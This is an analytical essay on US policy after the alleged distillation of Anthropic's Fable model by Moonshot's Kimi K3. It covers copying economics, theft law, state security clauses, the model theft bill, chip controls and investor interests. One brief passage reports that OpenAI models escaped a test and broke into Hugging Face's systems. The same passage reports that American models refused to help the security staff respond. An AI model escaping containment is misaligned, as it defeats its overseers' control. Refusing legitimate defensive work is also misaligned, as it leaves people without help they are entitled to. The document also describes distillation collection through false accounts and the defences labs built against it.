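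### Whether Moonshot copied Fable

Moonshot released K3 fifteen days after Fable's return on July 1. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought this was far too little time for Moonshot to collect enough answers, train a model on them and release it, SiliconANGLE reported. The Chinese ministry made a similar argument, citing the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases.

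Hancock is surely right that nobody trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers in two weeks. But Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on those answers after pretraining, which takes far less data and can be quick. If Moonshot wanted 20 billion tokens from Fable, about as much as the American model Olmo 3 used at that stage, it would need between 800,000 and 2 million exchanges at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the range Lambert assumed for the February campaigns. A network of 20,000 accounts, the size of one that Anthropic had found, could collect them in ten days if each account sent between four and ten requests a day.

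The training would take less time than the collection. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. With 2.8 trillion weights and 20 billion tokens, that is about 3.4 × 10²³ operations. A cluster of 5,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in roughly two days. This is a high estimate, because Moonshot's earlier Kimi models used only a small part of their weights on each token. Moonshot would then have had three days to test the result, which would be rushed but possible.

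Moonshot may also have had more than the fifteen days Hancock gives. The Commerce Department could only suspend access to a model that people were already using, so Moonshot could have collected answers before June 12.

The short interval therefore rules out the strong claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3 could still be true, because a company could do that and gain very little from it.

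Nathan Lambert made an argument that doesn't depend on dates. He said on a podcast that week that if training on a better model's answers were enough to match it, everyone would easily catch up to K3 or Z.ai's GLM by training on their answers. Anyone with the hardware can run an open model and record as many answers as they like, without using false accounts or risking a ban. Yet other companies had not caught up this way, and he did not expect them to. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and reinforcement learning becomes more important. This is a good reason to think that Moonshot's engineers did most of the work on K3, but it isn't evidence about whether they also used false accounts.

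OpenAI had good reason to join in the accusation but was cautious. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on July 22 that it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had distilled GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

In July, Sacks could fairly call the accusation about Fable unproven, because the government had published no evidence for it. The advisory of September 8 repeated the accusation but included no logs. But he was applying a stricter standard than in 2025, when OpenAI's undisclosed evidence was enough for him to call the case against DeepSeek substantial. By July 2026, Anthropic had disclosed more than OpenAI had in 2025, reporting 3.4 million exchanges from accounts whose metadata matched Moonshot's senior staff. Because those exchanges took place before Fable existed, they don't show that Moonshot did the same with Fable, though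 they make it more believable that it would try.

Lack of proof is also a better argument against punishing Moonshot now than against investigating it. Anthropic could show its logs to an independent examiner without publishing them, which would at least establish whether someone had collected Fable's answers on a large scale and who probably did it. The findings would weaken either Sacks's complaint or Anthropic's.

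### Ordinary practice or theft

Nvidia's co-signers call distillation "a widely used technique" and place it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but they distinguish it from unlawful extraction from closed models. Kratsios made nearly the same distinction, writing that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that large-scale, covert distillation of proprietary American technology is unacceptable.

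Both sides accept that some distillation is fine and some isn't, so the fact that the technique is common settles little. The objection is that Moonshot allegedly got the answers through false accounts, for a use the seller had forbidden, and from a country where the seller doesn't offer the product.

It is harder to say whether that is legally theft. Copyright probably won't help the American developers much, because American courts require a human author and a model's answers usually lack one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021, so breaking a website's terms may not be enough to violate it.

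The Defend Trade Secrets Act comes closer to covering distillation. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which it defines to include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. Questioning a product to find out how it works looks like reverse engineering, but opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. A developer would still have to convince a court that answers it sold to customers contained a secret, which would be easier for the reasoning it hides than for the text it displays. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, says that the computer fraud and trade secrets laws are probably not enough against coordinated copying on an industrial scale.

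Sacks is right that copying outputs differs legally and technically from copying weights. "Theft" is an imprecise word for copying outputs, and Heck's "industrial espionage" is even less precise. But Sacks's distinction doesn't address the false accounts, which are the best reason to call the conduct wrongful and which "fraud" would describe fairly well. When he tells the developers to enforce their terms of service, he concedes that the conduct may have violated those terms.

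The ministry's claim that Americans distil Chinese models has the same weakness. If the licence allows it, a developer who downloads published weights and trains on their output is doing what the publisher invited people to do. The comparison would hold only if the Americans had deceived a Chinese company that was trying to keep them out.

### The developers' own training data

People have made the charge of hypocrisy since the DeepSeek episode. 404 Media made most of the argument in its headline, *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, and defended this as fair use. On the podcast, Sacks cited OpenAI's defence against the *New York Times* and argued that if a company may learn from an article without the newspaper's consent, it can hardly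 complain when another company learns from its model. Weber and Renbarger thought the two developers deserved the derision they received.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't clear Moonshot. In June 2025, in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. If the same distinction applies to distillation, training on Claude's answers might be acceptable but using false identities to collect them would not, and both companies did something wrong.

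The settlement gives some support to Sacks's view of the remedy. Anthropic paid the authors and kept selling Claude, and nobody told Claude's customers that they were using a tainted product. Under the same principle, Moonshot would owe Anthropic money and American companies could keep using K3. But collecting the money would be difficult, because Anthropic would have to get a Beijing company to obey an American court, whereas the authors sued a company in San Francisco. Sanctions appeal to officials partly because they don't require Moonshot's cooperation.

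Another difference is that K3 competes with Claude for the same programmers, often for the same tasks. AI developers used to argue that a chatbot doesn't replace a novel or a newspaper in this way, but many authors and publishers think it does, so Anthropic would have to be careful with that argument.

### Published weights and where they come from

Sacks also says that an open model is "not a Chinese model anymore" once its weights are public. Developers can run it on American machines and change it as they like, and no data goes back to China. According to ChinaTechNews, he cited the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines as examples on the podcast, saying that both had trained Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 further on their own data.

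Running a copy of K3 in Ohio addresses the fear that using the model means sending files to Beijing. People who think K3 contains stolen work would still object, because their complaint is about how Moonshot made the original. Sacks says that taking closed weights would be software theft, and he would presumably say the same if the thief then published them.

A model also keeps some of its trained behaviour after the move. Chinese developers train their public chatbots to stay within political limits, and further training may not remove all of that. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, section 1651 of the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and "derivative models" that others have substantially built from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.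 Under that definition, a product like Cursor's could count as Chinese for military purposes even if its American maker had spent heavily on improving it.

The argument is stronger as a point about what sanctions can achieve. Nobody could take back K3's weights after July 27. Sanctions could deprive Moonshot of money, chips and partners and discourage the next distillation campaign, but they couldn't return whatever Moonshot had taken from Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

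### The cost to American start-ups

The start-ups wrote in their letter that denying them models their foreign competitors can use would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". They made hardly any argument about Moonshot. Many of them run on Chinese models, so they have an obvious interest, but the harm they describe would be real even if every accusation against Moonshot were true.

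Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave them a good example that same week. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's security staff asked American models to help them respond, the models refused because of safety restrictions. Weber and Renbarger recounted that the staff then turned to Z.ai's open GLM model. Without a Chinese model, they might have found an American open one or worked more slowly.

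Brockman disputed the idea that open models save so much money. "Everything is running on the same hardware," he told reporters on July 23, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), adding that OpenAI aimed to be cheapest for any task. If he is right, losing K3 would cost the start-ups less than they fear. But customers would have reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep its prices low once the government had removed its cheapest competitors.

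The advocates were partly arguing against something nobody had publicly proposed. Officials were reportedly considering a ban or other limits on foreign open models, but Kratsios and Bessent spoke only of punishing covert distillation. Sacks would reply, with some grounds, that a label can work like a ban. Dean Ball, who by then worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote that he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies using Chinese models, through informal guidance that spread fear and doubt. Weber and Renbarger wondered whether Ball was predicting this or hoping for it. Sacks called such use of uncertainty "completely unacceptable".

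Trade secrets law could have a similar effect without any new rule. It can make a company liable for using a secret if the company had reason to know the secret was obtained improperly. No court has applied this to a model trained on another model's answers, and a court might well refuse to. But a cautious lawyer could tell a start-up that building on K3 became riskier once a White House official publicly accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic. Sacks's word "dagger" exaggerates the danger, since many open models face no such accusation, though his worry about the word "tainted" has some basis.

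He left out measures that would still let start-ups download Chinese models such as K3. The government could help American providers recognise copiers, pass warnings between them, or punish the resellers who supply copiers with accounts.

### Leaving it to the companies

Anthropic's new defences in October were close to what Sacks had recommended. Zhou described three kinds. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, since such edits can make a model reveal its reasoning, and kept older models from seeing the reasoning of newer ones. It added a two-stage system to detect bulk collection. It also made copying more expensive by cutting suspected copiers' quotas, banning accounts, and charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Sacks suggested that defences like these reduced the need for the government to step in.

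Anthropic acknowledged that these measures were losing it revenue and might disrupt honest users. It put the detector's false alarms at under 0.1%. If that is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a service with ten million honest accounts could flag almost ten thousand of them.

Companies also can't prevent distillation by acting separately. Anthropic asked other American developers and cloud providers to adopt similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to the least protected service. Providers have a reason to do too little, since each pays for its own safeguards but shares the benefit with the rest of the industry. Brockman also thinks that distillation is "ultimately" a technical question, but OpenAI was pressing the government to act on it at the same time. A company can reasonably take both positions if it believes its own defences will never be complete.

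### What Washington has done since

In July 2026, Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an administration official had called talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List preliminary, and that the Commerce Department was investigating how Moonshot and others had obtained their chips. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list for distillation. On November 15, Hansen (2026) still urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

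The government had also hesitated to blacklist Chinese firms before K3. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Sacks's arguments may have helped Moonshot in July, but the administration already had a diplomatic reason not to list Chinese firms.

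A listing might also have less effect than either side expects. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai has released several strong models since, and Americans can still download them, as Hugging Face's security staff did. The list mainly restricts what American companies can send to a listed firm, so listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get chips and software but would not remove K3 from computers that already have it.

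On April 15, a House member introduced a bill aimed at distillation, the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security explained that the bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Hansen was still calling for Congress to pass it seven months after the committee's vote.

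Other bills since the summer would favour or protect American models without punishing anyone. In September, legislators advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In October, a bipartisan group proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on resisting distillation. One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

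Other proposals would restrict government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models or software that relies on them. Senator Cotton has proposed a similar ban for all government contractors. Like a16z, he also wants the government to help American open models compete. Under these proposals, a start-up that sells only to private customers could keep using K3, but one that hoped for government work would have to reconsider using it.

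The executive branch's most forceful step was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times reported that the rule targets a way of using Nvidia's processors without importing them.

Congress was moving the same way. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three export bills to the annual defence act. The bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track advanced chips abroad, and restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

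In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, had asked for all three bills and the distillation bill. The distillation bill was not among those Scott approved. Legislators could agree on the chip measures without deciding whether Moonshot had copied Fable or whether such copying is theft, because those measures would slow Moonshot down either way.

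## Where accelerationists stand on rules that would protect models from theft

Advocates' positions on measures that would make theft harder are better evidence of their views on theft than their opposition to whole AI bills. A person may dislike most of a bill's duties and still want developers to secure their model weights. Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have written a duty to protect weights into three bills. In Washington, the arguments have been about chip sales, sanctions on those who copy models, and an export order that took two American models off the market.

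### The state security clauses

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in California had the strictest clause. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began. These had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded intruder, typically a state intelligence service, that breaks into a network and stays there.

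The bill therefore addressed theft by Chinese spies or similar attackers. It would have required a developer's protections to be reasonable and suited to the risk, but not to stop such attackers every time, which RAND had judged impossible that spring. Developers would also have had to tell the state's attorney general about any theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

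Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders.

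This duty is much weaker, because each developer chooses its own level of protection and breaks the law only if it fails to do what it published. Anthropic's admission in 2025 that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated state attackers would be acceptable under such a rule. The act also doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally means any weights the developer hasn't published, but a company could argue that it excludes a model already on sale, the one a thief would most likely want.

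SB 53 is also weaker on reporting, because a developer must tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. People who complain that Chinese theft is unproven have a good reason to want stricter reporting, since it would produce some of the missing evidence.

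New York's RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a developer to adopt a protocol describing "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for models within its control, as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records. The protections had to reduce the risk of unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors". Developers had to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

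Hochul had already negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act has the same clause on unreleased weights as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed successor with independent audits by state-licensed auditors, which could let outsiders check whether a developer's security matches its framework.

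None of these clauses would do much about distillation. The first version of RAISE mentioned it, but only to bring large distilled models under the same rules as the models they came from.

### What a16z objected to

Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, complaining about the bill's shifting thresholds, perjury penalties, vagueness, shutdown requirement and effect on open-source developers (a16z, 2024). The firm argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden the American industry.

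The letter addresses the security clause in one item of a list, which puts cybersecurity protections alongside testing procedures, annual reviews and audits as obligations that are "expensive and burdensome to comply with", especially for start-ups. It doesn't explain why a company able to spend $100 million training one model couldn't afford to protect it. When Wiener defended the threshold, the firm replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised more than $100 million. The bill could therefore have applied to start-ups, but their models would have been well worth stealing.

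Five months earlier, Andreessen had written that he assumed China was downloading the labs' research every night. Now his firm was describing a duty to defend against such intruders as a burden. These positions aren't strictly inconsistent. Andreessen thought the labs' defences were hopeless, and someone who thinks so may regard a legal duty to improve them as wasted money. A firm with a dozen objections to a bill may also oppose it despite liking one clause. But a16z did not use its letter to ask Wiener to keep the security clause and drop the rest.

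The letter does raise theft in one place, warning that competitors or "bad actors" could use a public records request to get proprietary information from the developers' filings. The bill that passed at the end of August exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests. It also covered fine-tuned models only if they cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. a16z had complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost.

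In their April 2026 paper, Ramaswamy and Perault argue that SB 1047 was unfair to open-source developers, who can't control what others do with a published model. As an example, they cite the bill's requirement for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections. But they leave out the next word, "cybersecurity", and the aim of preventing unauthorised access. They also don't mention that the clause covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers had no duty under it to secure copies of an open model that others had downloaded.

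Their argument works better against other parts of the bill. SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it, and to stop modified versions from posing unreasonable risks. Both duties continued after the weights left the developer's servers. Developers of open models had reason to fear these provisions, which had little to do with theft. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* goes further and lists "banning open source" among the bill's obligations, though the text contained no such ban.

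The firm's Ramaswamy and Perault object that early drafts of RAISE covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", since an open developer can't keep its model out of New York. The amended law has nearly the same scope, according to Morrison Foerster's account, but its $500 million revenue threshold now exempts small developers from having to publish a framework.

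SB 53 should have been easier for a16z to accept, because its clause on unreleased weights doesn't apply to developers that publish their weights. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, praised parts of the law for taking account of start-ups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI and encouraged states to lead where Congress should. Both objections are to the law as a whole and don't depend on whether labs should guard their weights.

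Y Combinator, under Garry Tan, also organised start-ups against SB 1047, arguing that people who misuse a model should be held responsible, not its developer. OpenAI opposed the bill too, saying national security was a matter for the federal government. Elon Musk, who had agreed with Andreessen about how easily a government could steal from OpenAI, supported the bill.

One critic addressed the security clause directly. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the wording about advanced persistent threats the bill's biggest flaw and says the bill's controls would give Chinese companies a competitive edge. The essay quotes a version without the word "reasonable", so the duty looks stricter than the one the legislature passed. It still raises a fair question about how a court would judge a company robbed by a determined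 foreign intelligence service.

### What they offered instead

The main alternative a16z proposes is still to punish harmful uses of AI. A representative of the firm said this in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argued for it in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

Applied to theft, the principle means prosecuting the thief. This can work against an insider whom American police can arrest, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows, but it does little against an intelligence officer in Beijing. Even in Ding's case, the files had been gone for well over two years by the time of the verdict. The 2024 letter also relies on criminal law, but it cites statutes against biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks to argue that SB 1047 was unnecessary. It doesn't offer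 them as a way to protect weights.

a16z based its recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan on competitiveness with China and asked the federal government to lead in regulating a national market for AI models. Ramaswamy and Perault want a new federal institute to give researchers and start-ups affordable computing power, data and testing tools. They also want government money for open-source projects and a preference for open tools in public purchasing, but they have no plan for protecting closed weights.

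Andreessen Horowitz has expertise on the subject. Anne Neuberger, who advises the firm on security, was President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. In October 2024, while she held that job, Biden signed a memorandum directing the intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against American AI companies as a top priority and to give the companies timely warnings. In July 2026 she joined Ben Horowitz on the firm's podcast. The firm's summary of the episode, *a16z Goes Global* (Horowitz, Neuberger and colleagues, 2026), lists cybersecurity, defence technology and AI infrastructure among the topics but does not mention model weights. This is weak evidence about her views, since a summary leaves out most of a conversation.

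David Sacks came closer to offering an alternative. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he signed with Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, called for defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats, and for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work. Companies could choose whether to accept the government's help, and the plan would require nothing of those that declined.

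In Washington, Sacks also worked to remove the state laws. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy". That December President Trump ordered Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law preempting state AI rules. Their draft was to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The order did not list the security of frontier models among these exceptions, though a federal law could still adopt the states' security clause. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring state laws aimed at model development for three years.

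By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also started sharing warnings about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Creative Collaboration's *The US just told China to stop copying its AI* (2026). The advocates usually prefer this kind of voluntary cooperation, though these are the companies they criticise most.

### The model theft bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish foreign copiers without imposing any security requirements on American developers, so it avoids the advocates' usual complaint about regulation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, co-sponsored it.

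The U.S. Congress text defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's abilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms of service that specifically forbid such use. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the number and timing of the questions, their concentration on particular skills, and coordination between accounts. Training that the model's owner permits would remain lawful.

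The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign firms that knowingly sell them accounts. An interagency committee would then vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the property of any attackers the department identified. American developers could choose to report attacks confidentially, and the Commerce Department would publish advice on defences.

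The bill's definition gives private companies a good deal of power. If OpenAI forbids competitors from training on its answers, a Chinese company that trains on them anyway could face sanctions even if it used its real name. Ben Thompson, who wants a law against such terms, would presumably object. LawAI argues that policy should focus on illegitimate access and avoid rules that could harm Americans and the open AI market. The bill's test for false credentials fits that advice better than its test for violated terms.

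The bill also does nothing about the theft of model weights. Its preamble mentions acquiring them, but its definition covers only querying a model, which can't yield its weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) told senators that weights are the property frontier companies most need to protect, and that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw effort away from other threats. She favoured measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence with companies. The bipartisan bill that Johnson reported in October is closer to this approach, since it would bring companies together on cyberdefence as well as ask for guidance on distillation.

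Supporters of the model theft bill include FDD Action, which says that China can get round the chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This overstates the case, because distillation still involves training a model. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

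The leading accelerationists have mostly kept quiet about the House bill. Ramaswamy and Perault did not discuss it in their paper, which they published six days after the House committee approved it. Their firm, a16z, later accepted targeted remedies for unlawful extraction by signing Nvidia's letter, so it may well have no objection to the bill. Tan said he would do nothing about distillation, which implies opposition, though he was not speaking about this bill in particular. Sacks has said that companies should enforce their own terms, which makes sanctions unnecessary in his view but doesn't commit him to fighting them. Huizenga filed the bill's text as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, but it had not become law by early December.

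### Chip sales

Sacks has been much more active on chips. He supported ending Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports and has defended selling weaker Nvidia chips to China, arguing that a total ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Creative Collaboration's article.

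That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act* lists support from FDD Action, the conservative group American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Sacks wrote "Correct" above a social media post that called the bill a plot by "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff to undermine the president's authority.

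He accepts some controls. The Action Plan he signed called for stricter enforcement and for exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are. These measures would hinder smugglers while leaving the government free to approve sales.

In the same April paper, a16z separately asks that export rules continue to exempt open-source software, including AI models, because a developer can't control who uses a published model abroad. This is reasonable for weights that anyone can download, but it has no bearing on whether Nvidia should sell chips to Chinese companies.

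### The June 2026 export order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 restricted an American developer far more than any state law had. According to a description Hansen cites, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get an individual export licence before letting any foreign national use either of its two most advanced models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. A company that can't check every customer's nationality can hardly obey such an order without withdrawing the model, and Anthropic withdrew both until July 1.

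An order like this makes theft harder, because outsiders can't copy a model by querying it while it is offline, and foreign employees without access can't leak it. But the order also cut off honest customers and did not address American insiders. American businesses lost the use of two of the country's best models for those 19 days, whereas the security clause in SB 53 had not delayed any release.

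By the logic of the race argument, the order deserved at least as much criticism as the state laws. Yet neither of Sacks's posts about Kimi K3, on July 17 and a week later, mentioned it. The president's administration had imposed the order on Anthropic and lifted it just over two weeks before the first post. Sacks was advising the president at the time and may have objected in private, but his public complaints that month were about rules that Anthropic and its allies wanted.

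### Positions by speaker and measure

| Speaker | Measure | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | SB 1047, including its security clause | Opposed | Costly for start-ups; China is catching up |
| Ramaswamy and Perault (a16z) | SB 1047 and early drafts of RAISE | Opposed | Open developers can't control later use |
| McCune (a16z) | SB 53 | Praised parts, opposed the approach | It regulates development, and Congress should lead |
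| Ramaswamy and Perault (a16z) | Export controls on open models | Want an exemption | Developers can't control use abroad |
| a16z | Model theft bill | No known position | None given |
| Y Combinator, under Tan | SB 1047 | Opposed | Those who misuse a model should answer for it |
| Sacks | State AI laws | Wants federal preemption | Regulatory capture and harm to start-ups |
| Sacks | Voluntary federal help with lab security | Supported | Hackers and insider threats |
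| Sacks | Chip exports to China | Favours some sales, with enforcement against smuggling | A total ban would help Huawei |
| Sacks | June 2026 order | Not mentioned in his main posts that July | None given |
| Khosla | Compulsory security for frontier labs | Supported | Economic war with China |
| FDD Action | Model theft bill and tighter chip controls | Supported | Copying gets round the chip controls |

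## What investors gain and lose from each claim

Most of the advocates own shares in start-ups, and they often oppose AI rules because of what the rules would cost start-ups. But the largest funds also own parts of the American developers that Chinese companies copy, so the advocates' financial interests are mixed and may not fully explain their arguments about China.

### Cheaper models and lighter rules

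A venture fund buys shares in young companies and makes most of its money when one of them goes public or is bought by a bigger company. Lower running costs make those shares worth more. A law like Colorado's, which applies to businesses that use AI, would raise costs for many companies in a typical fund. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," Andreessen wrote in November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). His firm, OpenAI and Google had lobbied for months for a presidential order against state AI laws, arguing among other things that a patchwork could give China an edge.

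Laws aimed at frontier developers matter much less to start-ups. The framework duty in California's SB 53 applies only to very large developers, so repealing that duty would save a start-up nothing. Most of the savings would go to OpenAI, its large competitors and their shareholders.

Cheap Chinese models also lower start-ups' costs. Suppose a company has $10 million in annual revenue, and its only direct cost is the $4 million it pays to use a closed model. Switching to an open model that does the same work at half the price would save it $2 million and raise its gross margin from 60% to 80%. Investors pay a good deal more for a software company with the higher margin.

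Martin Casado of a16z estimated that 20 to 30% of the companies seeking money from the firm run open models, and that about 80% of those use Chinese ones. That comes to about 16 to 24% of all applicants. He is widely misquoted as saying that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models.

The venture firm Sequoia Capital gives a higher estimate in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which says that most American AI start-ups "seem to be" using Chinese open weights somewhere in their products or development. Both estimates may be right, since a company can run its product on Claude and still use Alibaba's Qwen for a minor task. Sequoia also cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Dependence on Chinese models has probably grown since Casado made his estimate, but nobody has published a careful survey.

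If the government treated these models as stolen goods, the start-ups that use them would have to switch to another model, retest their products and repeat any training they had done on their own data. The start-ups might also be harder to sell, because a buyer's lawyers usually ask whether a company owns or has properly licensed its technology, and a founder who had built on Kimi K3 would find that question hard to answer.

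A fund that mostly owns companies that buy AI gains from lighter rules and tolerance of distillation. It would do just as well with cheap American open models, which may be why investors also describe reliance on Chinese ones as a danger. In its introduction to *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), an interview with a founder of the coding company Sourcegraph, a16z says that the Chinese models behind American AI "should terrify Washington" and blames "regulatory fear" for the shortage of American alternatives.

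### Stakes in the developers that lose from copying

a16z also has a large interest in closed models. Quartz reported that it co-led a round in which OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. At that price, 1% of OpenAI is worth $8.5 billion, more than half of the $15 billion that Garfinkle (2026) reported a16z had raised for its new funds in January. The firm also invested in Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok models are among those the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies distilled.

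It is harder to tell whether a ban on Chinese models would help or hurt other a16z investments. Casado led the firm's investment in the coding company Cursor, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), and Cursor built on a Chinese model. The firm also led the first funding round of Thinking Machines, which competes with Chinese open models. According to Sequoia, Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start the next stage of training. A ban would remove some of Thinking Machines' competitors, but also a model it has used for training.

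An outsider can't tell which interest is larger without knowing the size of each stake and how much copying reduces OpenAI's value. But a fund with both kinds of investment would have reason to want action against covert copying while keeping the resulting models available. a16z took roughly this position when it signed Nvidia's open letter.

Sequoia, which also took part in OpenAI's funding round, has a more detailed proposal. It points out that American companies may train on the outputs of a Chinese open model but not on those of GPT or Claude, whose terms forbid it. It wants American developers to sell training rights to vetted Western companies, perhaps for older models or a limited set of skills, while the fight against foreign distillation continues. Start-ups could then legally train on these models' outputs, and OpenAI would be paid for it. The proposal suits Sequoia's portfolio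 very well, and it is also one of the more sensible ideas in the debate.

### Sacks's investments

David Sacks sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI after joining the government, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public reported. The *New York Times* counted 438 investments in companies that pitch themselves as AI companies, though Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt* noted that many may not be. According to Fortune (2025), the *Times* concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denied.

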